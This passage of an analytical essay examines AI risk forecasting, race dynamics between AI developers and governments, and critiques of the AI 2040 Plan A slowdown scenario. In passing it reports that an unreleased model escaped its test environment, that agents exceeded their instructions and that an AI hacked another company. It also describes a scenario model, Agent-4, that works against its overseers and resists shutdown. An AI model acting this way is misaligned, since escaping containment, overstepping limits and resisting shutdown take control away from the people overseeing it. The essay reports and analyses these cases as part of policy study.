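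Borjas and Breznau had found an effect in 88% of 883 models, using a looser standard of significance. So the disagreement is about which models are reasonable, the same kind of choice that they say ideology influences. With only nine anti-immigration teams, there is too little data to settle it, and both a moderate effect of ideology and no effect remain plausible. The large spread of results isn't in dispute, but Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, gives an explanation for it that doesn't depend entirely on bias. The teams could choose among six measures of support, from pensions to housing, and at least two measures of immigration, so some were answering different questions.

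Borjas and Breznau also describe two earlier experiments that assigned the political conclusion at random. In one, psychologists reviewed one of two manuscripts that differed only in whether student activists who had occupied a building had higher or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the version that favored the activists more highly. In the other, Norwegian researchers read about an invented study on relations between majority and minority groups, and rated the same design more highly when the conclusion was left-liberal. Random assignment makes these results easier to interpret than a comparison of teams, but they concern how researchers judge research, not how they produce it. They are still relevant to AI scenarios because scenario writers often rely on comments from friendly readers to find mistakes.

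### From immigration data to AI forecasts

The immigration researchers had survey data from 31 countries. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no past cases to count, which leaves more room for their prior beliefs. Suppose two people start by putting a risk at 10% and 40%, and each gives the starting belief as much weight as ten observed cases. After they see n cases, the gap between their estimates is

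30 × 10 / (10 + n) percentage points

After 90 cases the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 3, but with no cases it is still 30. So if politics affects where people start, its influence should last longer in AI forecasting than in immigration research. Forecasters also choose what to compare AI with, much as researchers choose a statistical model. The skeptics compared it with slow social change and the worried participants compared it with animal extinctions, and both groups did so before they wrote down a number.

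Participants in the immigration study were also asked about immigration law, the policy closest to the research question. The equivalent for AI would be a question about pausing or regulating AI, and party membership would be a poor substitute. It also isn't obvious which answer a person would prefer given their politics. A commenter on the blog post observed that some libertarians favor immigration partly because it might reduce support for welfare programs, so they would welcome evidence of this effect that many left-leaning supporters of immigration would dislike. In the case of AI, one progressive might welcome a high estimate of risk as a reason to regulate technology companies, while another might distrust it as a distraction from the harm those companies already do. These effects could cancel out, leaving no correlation between party and forecast even though politics had influenced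 both people.

Individual differences may also matter more than any political effect. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the forecasts of the 11 participants who were worried about AI risk still ranged from 2.4% to 55%.

### An experiment with stated premises

A better experiment would randomly assign participants different political assumptions. Participants would first fill in a questionnaire about their politics, their views on AI regulation and their confidence in governments. Several weeks later, when they were no longer thinking about the questionnaire, they would all read the same short summary of the technical evidence and estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. One group would have to assume that the United States, China and the leading companies keep racing until at least 2040. Another would have to assume that they agree by 2030 to limit the most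 powerful systems, and that inspectors confirm they comply. A third would get no political assumption.

Suppose the group told to assume racing gave an average forecast of 20%, and the group told to assume an agreement gave 8%. If the group given no premise also averaged 20%, its members would be answering as if racing were certain. An average of 14% would imply that they thought racing and an agreement were about equally likely.

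The question needs careful wording, because readers can infer things that a premise doesn't state. Someone who reads that the United States and China have signed an agreement might infer that a serious accident prompted it, and raise her estimate of the danger. To prevent this, the question could say that the agreement was part of a trade settlement and came before any serious accident.

The same experiment could show how politics affects a forecast, if it does. Here are three invented forecasters:

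| Forecaster | Chance that racing continues | Risk if it continues | Risk if it stops | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 20% | 5% | 18.5% |
| Ben | 50% | 20% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Carla | 90% | 13% | 5% | 12.2% |

Ben and Carla give almost the same overall forecast, but Ben is more hopeful than Ana about politics and Carla is more hopeful about the technology. If all three assume that racing continues, Ben and Ana both say 20% while Carla says 13%. So if forecasters on the left and right differed only as Ana and Ben do, the difference would disappear once the experimenters told them to assume that racing continues. If it remained, political beliefs might affect forecasts in some other way, such as through trust in the companies' safety teams, or something else might explain both the forecasters' politics and their forecasts.

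The experiment would need more people than most studies of AI forecasting have had. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, each group needs about 112 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 7.5 points. The total is about 336 people, which would take roughly 3,400 invitations at Field's 10% response rate. A smaller study could ask each person for all three estimates, starting with the one that has no premise, but participants would then see what the researchers were testing.

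Comparing left and right would be even harder. If 3% of participants were conservative, as in the survey of alignment researchers, a sample of 336 people would include about ten conservatives. The organizers would have to recruit more, perhaps among economists and national security analysts, and then rule out profession as the cause of any difference. They should also publish their analysis plan before collecting data, including how they will classify professions, since the immigration result depended on how four teams were classified.

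## Is competition between AI developers assumed or derived?

A forecaster who expects a race between AI developers should be able to explain why it would happen, whereas an experimenter can tell participants to assume one. The usual explanation is that each company expects to get most of the profit and influence if it builds powerful AI first. If a company slows down to make its system safer, it alone is set back by the delay, while everyone benefits from avoiding a disaster. It also can't be sure that its rivals would slow down. So every company may keep hurrying even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes this as a collective action problem and notes that Elon Musk has explained his participation by saying that the race would go on without him.

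A forecaster whose story opens with companies already racing has assumed the race rather than derived it by working through these incentives.

### A model with two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) states the argument as a mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

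A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 know nobody's capability, including their own, and both choose a safety level of 0.80, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety to 0.79 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Since winning is worth 0.80, the gain is about 0.008. The extra danger lowers its expected payoff by only about 0.005, because its safety level matters only when it wins, which is half the time. Both teams therefore keep cutting until they reach 0.50, where the gain and the loss are equal and the chance of disaster is 50%. The general formula for the safety level is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

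The result changes if the teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes larger risks the weaker it is. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader needs to be only just fast enough to discourage the second team, so its safety level is its lead divided by e. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with µ = 1:

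| Enmity | Teams know nothing about capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

### Which premises produce the danger

The teams in this model can't choose not to build AI. Armstrong and colleagues therefore assume the race and derive how much safety the teams give up.

High enmity produces much of the danger, but the middle column shows that friendlier teams can still face a substantial risk of disaster. With an enmity of only 0.1, the chance of disaster is 39% if each team knows only its own capability. A team that took more care would often lose to a slightly weaker team that took slightly more risk, so one team's caution does little to prevent disaster.

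An enforceable agreement on complete safety would remove the danger where the teams would otherwise take risks. If the two teams that know nothing about capability, with e = 1, promise each other complete safety, each can expect a payoff of 0.50 instead of 0.25. But a team that secretly cut its safety to about 0.82 would win two-thirds of the time and could expect about 0.54. The promise is therefore likely to collapse without a penalty, though an expected penalty of 0.05 would make cheating unprofitable. Armstrong and colleagues mention such agreements only briefly, as a way to avoid a race to the bottom.

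The result also depends on how much speed a team gains by skipping precautions. If skill matters twice as much (µ = 2 instead of 1), two teams that know nothing about either team's capability choose complete safety even at full enmity. Nobody knows the real value of µ for AI, so the model is more useful for identifying what makes a race dangerous than for predicting how dangerous the AI race is.

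### Competition in *AI 2027* and a later scenario

Competition matters most in *AI 2027* when the story splits into two endings. Researchers at OpenBrain, the leading American company, have found frightening but inconclusive evidence that their best model is working against them, and China is only a few months behind. OpenBrain and senior defense officials have to decide whether to continue or go back to a weaker model. They would personally lose a lot of power by slowing down, so they have a reason to continue apart from competition with China.

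The authors partly derive how close China is. They give it about 10% of the world's AI computing power, which isn't enough to keep up, and then have it steal OpenBrain's model. As in the model with full information, a smaller lead leaves less room for caution. But they treat the decision as a choice between racing and falling back, and a joint delay with China isn't one of the options. Even in the slower ending, the United States merges its leading projects and spends its lead on safety while competition with China continues. It makes a deal only after both countries have superintelligence and its own is stronger. (*AI 2040*, the group's later scenario, does include an agreement between the two countries.)

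AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* came out of a research fellowship, with help from Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues. It gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind at the start of 2027. It makes this change because several companies were close together at the start of 2026. The other main change is that OpenBrain's misaligned model, Agent-4, resists shutdown instead of accepting it.

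In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% if no team knows anything about capability and enmity is at its maximum. Parts of the new scenario fit this model. Executives release their AI agents early to win customers and investors, and a flaw that one agent introduces into hospital software kills four patients. NeuroMorph, which made the agent, then raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%, but still deploys a new model that it isn't sure about, because OpenBrain is pulling ahead.

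But competition also leads to some caution in the story. Elaris has a reputation for reliability, so it keeps its AI's reasoning readable for longer than its rivals do, although this slows it down. NeuroMorph and Elaris merge after a leaked memo about Agent-4 alarms the public. When the president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, the United States can still rely on another company's model, which makes the order easier to give. The 2013 model can't represent this possible benefit of competition because it has no government.

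The scenario doesn't isolate the effect of competition, however. It keeps the dates the same because changing too many things would confuse the comparison, but it also makes alignment slightly easier, the government somewhat more competent and AI better at persuasion. The president might have shut Agent-4 down because there were three companies, or because the scenario assumes a more competent government.

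### Forty-three games

A game in which people play governments and companies might show whether a race develops without an author deciding that it will. In Intelligence Rising, at least four players or teams represent actors such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what the three lead facilitators learned from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

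Technology companies generally raced. They emphasized safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. American companies typically sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Players did agree to slow down, usually after a government had taken control of companies or partnered with them, but they found it hard to trust one another and often cheated. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation.

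The game's rules probably explain some of the companies' racing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the game deals specifically with race-like conditions and is meant partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The racing is therefore weak evidence about how real companies behave. Other patterns are more informative because the race setting doesn't so obviously require them. For example, teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, which doesn't fit well with a model in which only the first AI counts.

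The players may also have come to the game expecting a race. The facilitators noticed that participants' knowledge of AI risk grew over the four years, and players who have read about an AI race know how a company in one is supposed to act. American players also had trouble switching between playing a Republican president and a Democratic one. If they find that hard, their portrayals of Chinese leaders are probably even less reliable.

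The findings come from the facilitators' recollections, which an outside expert collected in a structured way, so words such as "often" and "generally" don't give a rate usable in a forecast. A better test would randomly assign half of the groups to start with working inspections and a history of kept promises. If those groups raced just as often as the others, the rules about trust would matter less than the incentives to win.

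### Reasons to think that a race is a choice

In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, questions whether AI development is an arms race. She argues that the comparison fails if winning is likely to destroy the winner. She also built simple spreadsheet models in which two players trade speed against safety. Whether a player should go faster depended on guesses, and plausible guesses supported either answer.

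A small change to the 2013 model illustrates her point. Suppose both teams can choose to stop, and each values a world without advanced AI at 0.30, an invented number. Enmity is at its maximum, and the teams are equally likely to win if both race.

| What the teams do | One team's payoff if AI has a 50% chance of being safe | Its payoff if AI has a 10% chance of being safe |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0.30 | 0.30 |
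| It races alone | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Both race | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 | 0 |

If AI has a 50% chance of being safe, racing is better for each team whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. If the chance is only 10%, a team should stop if it expects its rival to stop, and race only if it is fairly sure that its rival will race. So when leaders believe AI is more dangerous, they have less need to fear that a rival will cheat. But if one leader thinks AI is 50% likely to be safe and the other thinks 10%, the first will race and the second will have little reason to trust a promise to stop.

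Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down or left alone, including human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear power and, for decades, trials of a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The list disproves the claim that people always build whatever would be profitable. It is weaker evidence about AI, because few of these technologies seemed likely to give a state a decisive advantage over a rival. Biological weapons are a closer comparison, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret program after signing the 1972 treaty banning them.

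Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, accept much of the standard argument for a race. They estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Even a joint American and Chinese pause might last only a couple of years unless other countries had to follow it. They therefore argue for stopping in every country instead of speeding up in the United States. Their draft agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

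They openly assume that developers aren't on track to make superintelligence safe in time, that governments won't trust one another but can check compliance by tracking AI chips, and that the United States and China together could get nearly every other country to join. They also admit that the political will doesn't yet exist, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections might expose secrets.

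So the only competition assumption they share with people who want to beat China is that a country will lose its lead if it stops alone. This is compatible with an agreement, and may even be a reason for one. It supports a forecast of a race only if we also assume that nobody will reach an agreement, which needs its own evidence.

### Offers to slow down

Some evidence had appeared by late 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its closed test environment. OpenAI paused training again in September after AI agents exceeded their instructions. It then delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers raised concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

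OpenAI's pauses contradict the assumption that no company would hold back a model while rivals were close, but they don't show how much OpenAI was willing to sacrifice. OpenAI says the September pause had "a real competitive cost", but it had other reasons to be careful. The company had recently suffered public embarrassment, and Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, mentions resignations and a shortage of computing power so severe that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

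Proposals for joint action also became common. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reported that OpenAI called in June for an international organization able to slow development, shortly after Anthropic had asked for an option to pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer".

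In November, Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training (lower is better). Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but they also wrote that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

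Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on perplexity. His first objection, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that perplexity misses what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, when it practices tasks and gets feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model but scores 137 on Anthropic's internal capability measure, compared with 149 for o3, so a perplexity limit would stop the weaker model first. Kaplan also argues that companies could easily make a model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model, and that the limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce misaligned AI. Besides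 perplexity, he wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had made one of the same criticisms two days earlier. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls a simple perplexity limit good but worse than other proposals, partly because companies could cheat. For example, a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so would presumably score badly on ordinary text.

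These are reasonable technical objections, and neither Kaplan nor Larsen and colleagues oppose limits as such. But a company that wanted to avoid any limit could also keep finding faults in each measure, and outsiders can't yet tell which objections are sincere. The offers don't show who is sincere either. In the two-team model, even a team that plans to cheat wants its rival to promise complete safety. Suppose someone gives a working agreement a 20% chance, and thinks leaders would make such offers 90% of the time if an agreement were coming and 60% of the time if it weren't. The offers should raise that person's estimate only to about 27%.

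Publishing the figures is more informative because it has a downside for OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that it gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. In the 2013 model, such information can make a race more dangerous. But companies need it to check whether their rivals are keeping to a limit, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. If the talks fail, the companies will still know more about how close their rivals are.

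As of December 5, 2026, no company was bound by a joint limit. The evidence therefore counts against the premise that companies never slow down on their own, but it provides much less evidence about whether several of them would keep a promise that put them at a disadvantage for a year.

### Can forecasting a race help to cause one?

In the table with the option of stopping, a team's choice can depend on what it expects its rival to do. If AI has a 10% chance of being safe, a team should stop if it thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to stop. Suppose the true chance of a rival stopping is 30%, but an influential forecast convinces both teams that it is 10%. Both will race, and the forecast will look correct. If AI has a 50% chance of being safe, the forecast makes no difference, because both teams would race anyway.

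OpenAI's history suggests that expecting a race to build AI can add competitors to it. In a 2015 email that became public during Musk's lawsuit against the company, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. They may have been right that others would have built advanced AI without them, but by acting on that belief they gave Google another competitor.

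States have made similar mistakes. In the late 1950s, American officials predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap". By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had very few. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It would have built many missiles without the bad forecast, but the fear of falling behind made restraint harder to defend.

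In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners and make cooperation harder. Such talk can also have the opposite effect. In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI workers asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing down, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They would have had less reason to ask if they had thought their own company could safely stop by itself.

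## Can governments do what the scenarios ask of them?

The AI workers who signed the July 2026 petition wanted the US government to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate a slowdown with other countries. Its general strength doesn't settle whether it could, because a state can be good at one task and bad at a closely related one. In 2020 the US government helped companies develop a Covid-19 vaccine in less than a year, but the first test kits its disease agency sent out that February were faulty. China built a hospital in Wuhan in about ten days, but a few weeks earlier the city's police had reprimanded a doctor for warning colleagues about the virus.

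Officials who order a halt to a dangerous training run also have to keep that order in force when a court, a lobbyist or the next president objects.

### The agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that details what a slowdown would require of governments. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wants the change to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

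| When | What happens | What governments have to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes a modest AI transparency law | Write technical rules and check that companies follow them |
| 2028 | AI dominates the US presidential election | Turn the winner's campaign promise into policy |
| 2029 | The US and China declare their AI computers, stop new training and negotiate | Find nearly all AI chips, most of them privately owned |
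| Around 2030 | They take joint control of the chip supply and open data centers to each other's inspectors | Direct private companies and admit a rival's staff |
| Early 2030s | Training speeds up under a limit on AI ability that both countries raise together | Judge how dangerous a system is and agree on each new limit |
| Mid-2030s | They stop for several years at about the level of the best human experts | Turn down large profits and a possible military advantage |
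| About 2040 | They allow superintelligence | Decide that it is safe |

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the inspections in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can order them to sell only to licensed customers. Most existing chips are in data centers too large to hide, and many of the rest can be traced through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that these methods would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

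The equipment for monitoring what a data center is doing would take a year or two to get ready, so the countries can't start with it. According to *A short summary of AI 2040* (2026), they first declare their computers and pause all new training, then work out the lasting rules. The pause lasts about six months. *AI 2040 transparency plan* (2026), a supplement to the scenario, argues that declarations and physical inspections would be enough to enforce this kind of ban.

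Training then resumes, but companies have to publish their research and show how they train each model, which helps firms in other countries catch up. Each side can also destroy the other's new data centers if the deal breaks down. The data centers contain off switches that the rival controls. The American data centers are in Mongolia and the Chinese ones are in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. Other countries agree to the rules in exchange for access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth.

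### The authors' odds

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the newsletter writer Dave Friedman reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening. He adds that their own analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures imply a 1.6% to 7.8% chance that the agreement happens and lasts a decade without collapse or serious impairment. If the risk of failure were the same every year, 48% over ten years would mean about 6.3% a year.

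Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, give a range of 5% to 20% for a broader target, Plan A "or something like it". When Kokotajlo appeared on a Lawfare podcast in August 2026, the host said that he had raised his own figure from 15% to 18% after an OpenAI system hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Kokotajlo also puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A.

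A recommendation can be good even if it is unlikely to succeed, since a 5% chance of avoiding a disaster may be well worth pursuing. But because the odds are low, *AI 2040* is not evidence that its authors expect governments to behave this well.

### What a plan can test when America always chooses well

Alexander says the United States "makes only good choices" in Plan A, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart the United States when they have a reason to. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't assume the political change that the policy depends on.

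This rule is too strict for a recommendation. An engineer can find out whether a bridge design would stand without predicting that the city will pay for it. If we grant that America makes good choices, Plan A can test whether its steps come in a workable order, whether China would have reasons to agree and whether either side could cheat.

But a government that chooses well may still be unable to carry out its choice. A president who wants to inspect every data center still needs inspectors, money and a legal right to enter. The scenario therefore needs an especially rigorous account of what American agencies can do, but this is one of its less developed parts. *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), the group's list of unfinished work, includes a heading on US domestic governance.

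The stipulation also covers a long period. A deal made in 2029 would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. If each winner had an 80% chance of keeping the deal, it would have a 64% chance of surviving both elections.

Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts of Plan A, criticizes its "selective optimism". Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) summarizes his argument as being that readers can't easily tell which events Plan A recommends and which it includes to be realistic. Larsen answered by pointing to a supplement that lists the assumptions. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project says it wishes it had separated the two better, but it blames the format and considers other ways of recommending AI policy worse. This defense has some force, because a list of proposals without a story can hide the same optimism. Still,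 Plan A gives little help to a reader who wants to know whether Congress would act, because the story assumes that Congress does what it should.

### Each country with the other's strengths

Friedman argues that being frightened enough doesn't make a government capable of whatever a crisis requires. China is good at financing infrastructure, directing firms and mobilizing industry, but much worse at independent auditing, honest disclosure of military work and accepting outside limits on the Communist Party. The United States has stronger courts, private expertise and allies, but can't quickly direct companies. In his view, Plan A assumes that the United States can direct industry the way China does and that China will be as open to audits as the United States.

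This is the best criticism of the plan, though the US and China each provide a partial exception. The US government ended civilian car production within about ten weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor, so fear can give it temporary control of industry. It also had a declared war, a cooperative Congress and military contracts to offer the car companies. China has accepted international inspections of chemical plants since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, but these are far less intrusive than a permanent foreign presence in its best AI research centers, with the results open to the public.

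The AI Futures Project expects outside experts to make up for officials' lack of knowledge, since anyone could examine the published research. Friedman accepts that this would help officials understand what companies are doing, but points out that an outside expert can't issue a binding order, hear an appeal or enforce a penalty. He also doubts the schedule. Plan A goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years, but by the project's own assessment, work on inspections and large-scale monitoring hasn't started or isn't on track.

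### When a shared danger is enough for a deal

The American and Chinese governments could both fear uncontrolled AI and still fail to agree, because they would disagree about who keeps the lead. To win China's agreement, Plan A offers it access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman thinks these concessions would make the plan unacceptable in Washington, and that Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment.

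A simple model shows when the danger is enough. Suppose a race ends in disaster with probability d, which is worth nothing to either country, and otherwise the winner gets everything. An agreement avoids the disaster and divides the same total. The United States thinks it would win the race with probability p, and China thinks that China would win with probability q. Neither will accept less than it expects from racing, so a deal is possible only if

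(p + q)(1 − d) ≤ 1

If both countries think the United States has an 80% chance of winning, their estimates of their own chances, p and q, add up to 1, and any danger of disaster leaves room for a deal. If that danger, d, is 30%, the United States would insist on at least 56% of the total and China on at least 14%. But if the United States puts its own chance at 90% and China puts its own at 60%, then with the same danger they would insist on at least 63% and 42%, which add up to more than 100%. A division could satisfy both only if they put the danger at one third or more.

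So Friedman is right that shared fear may not be enough, and judging by the model, overconfidence about winning is a large part of the problem. The blogger 1a3orn argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that China, which leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries, may not believe that an American lead of about eight months in AI would doom it. Kokotajlo replied that if China caught up or failed to see the danger, that would seriously weaken the argument for why it would want a deal, and that the United States might then want a deal more.

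Friedman also argues that monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to stay in the agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran supports him. Inspectors kept finding that Iran was observing the main limits, and President Trump withdrew in 2018 anyway. Alexander uses the same deal, along with the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, to explain why Plan A can't go too slowly. Plan A expects its own agreement to decay, so it aims to finish within a decade or two.

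### Courts, Congress and other countries

Friedman argues that Plan A treats the United States as if the president could direct all of it. But Congress controls spending, companies own the data centers and can sue, and states influence energy and construction. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. A president could avoid the Senate with an executive agreement, but a successor could easily cancel it. A treaty would be only somewhat safer, since a later president might withdraw from it, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

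The AI Futures Project thinks critics underestimate the powers that presidents already have. In its reply to Krier, it writes that a president can take control of a company's work under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national security, or cut off its revenue with export controls. One reader objected that using these powers would use up a lot of political support and that the government might lose in court. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills. These powers are real, but a ten-year program can't depend on orders that judges might overturn in the first year.

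Foreign governments also have their own interests. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union each have some control over the chip supply, and Friedman expects them to bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and access. Alexander is less worried, and describes the places outside the United States and China that make AI chips as client states on very short leashes. The Dutch example falls between these views. Under American pressure, the Netherlands stopped ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China in 2019, but it did not impose broader limits on older machines until 2023.

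The plan to exchange data centers also depends on Canada and Mongolia. Kyle Corbitt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers in their country so that the United States could easily attack the facilities there. Mowshowitz thinks the voters would agree if the money were good enough. Friedman worries that a government could be tempted to strike early during a false alarm, because the data centers are meant to be easy to destroy. Nuclear powers, by contrast, hide missiles in submarines so that they can survive a surprise attack.

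### How fast would officials have to decide?

Tom Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A, which would pause most software improvements but let the world keep building computers. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), he worries about what would happen if the plan broke down. He estimates that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the countries then started racing, AI systems could improve themselves much faster than they could have in 2030.

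How much faster is uncertain. Davidson uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project that ten times the computing power makes this process about five times as fast, while Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his guess was about three times. For a process that would have taken a year in 2030, these estimates give the following times:

| Deal breaks down in | Growth in computing power since 2030 | If each tenfold increase makes it 5 times as fast | If each tenfold increase makes it 3 times as fast |
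|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

The actual times would probably be longer. As one commenter pointed out, researchers sometimes have to wait for one experiment to finish before they can design the next, however many computers they have. Still, a government might have only weeks to detect cheating, confirm it and respond.

Plan A responds to cheating by destroying the cheater's new data centers, but Davidson mainly doubts whether a government would go through with it. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation holds each side back, whereas Plan A requires a government to act despite that fear. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centers, but would then lose its own. China's computing power would also fall from more than half of America's to about a tenth, because older American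 computers would survive. By then both sides might have to destroy robots and factories too, which could mean destroying most of the physical economy.

The AI Futures Project had considered this problem, and Davidson raised it in comments on a draft. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A could work without the off switches but would be riskier, because frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centers anyway. Davidson leans toward a different plan, in which countries stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. He also worries that Plan A would leave China in a much stronger position if the deal failed, since China would have nearly caught up in computing power and algorithms.

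### Rules for disagreement, and limits on the state

Governments would also have to settle ordinary disputes. In one scene, set in 2031, a Chinese company nearly builds AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators find this acceptable, but American regulators think it is dangerous. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. 1a3orn observes that international agreements usually include a procedure for settling disputes without threats, and doubts that either country would let its rival cripple its economy without such a procedure.

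Kokotajlo replied that the group had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better idea. He thinks open research and the threat of destruction would be an improvement even if governments had to improvise the rest. The gap seems fixable. The United States and the Soviet Union created a standing commission in 1972 to handle disputes about their arms agreements. A similar body could at least keep most disagreements away from the two leaders, though deciding who breaks a tie would be harder.

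Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, has almost the opposite worry, that a state able to carry out Plan A could also carry out mass repression. In his view, the plan treats concentrated power mainly as a problem of AI companies, and its inspections are designed to catch countries that break the deal rather than officials who abuse their power. He also asks whether the authors know how the Chinese state works, since they expect its public to see what regulators are doing and why. He prefers trial and error, with precautions for a narrow set of risks such as biological weapons.

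The AI Futures Project answers that Plan A would spread power among more companies and countries, and that published research would make unfair treatment of a company easier to notice. It also argues that delaying superintelligence would allow ten more years of trial and error. This answers the charge of central planning well, but only partly answers the charge of repression. 1a3orn points out that the plan would guarantee private use, with no stored records, for at most the equivalent of 100,000 high-end AI chips worldwide, while allowing the equivalent of 100 billion chips without such privacy. Kokotajlo says the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and thinks surveillance would be worse under most alternatives.

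### What governments did in 2026

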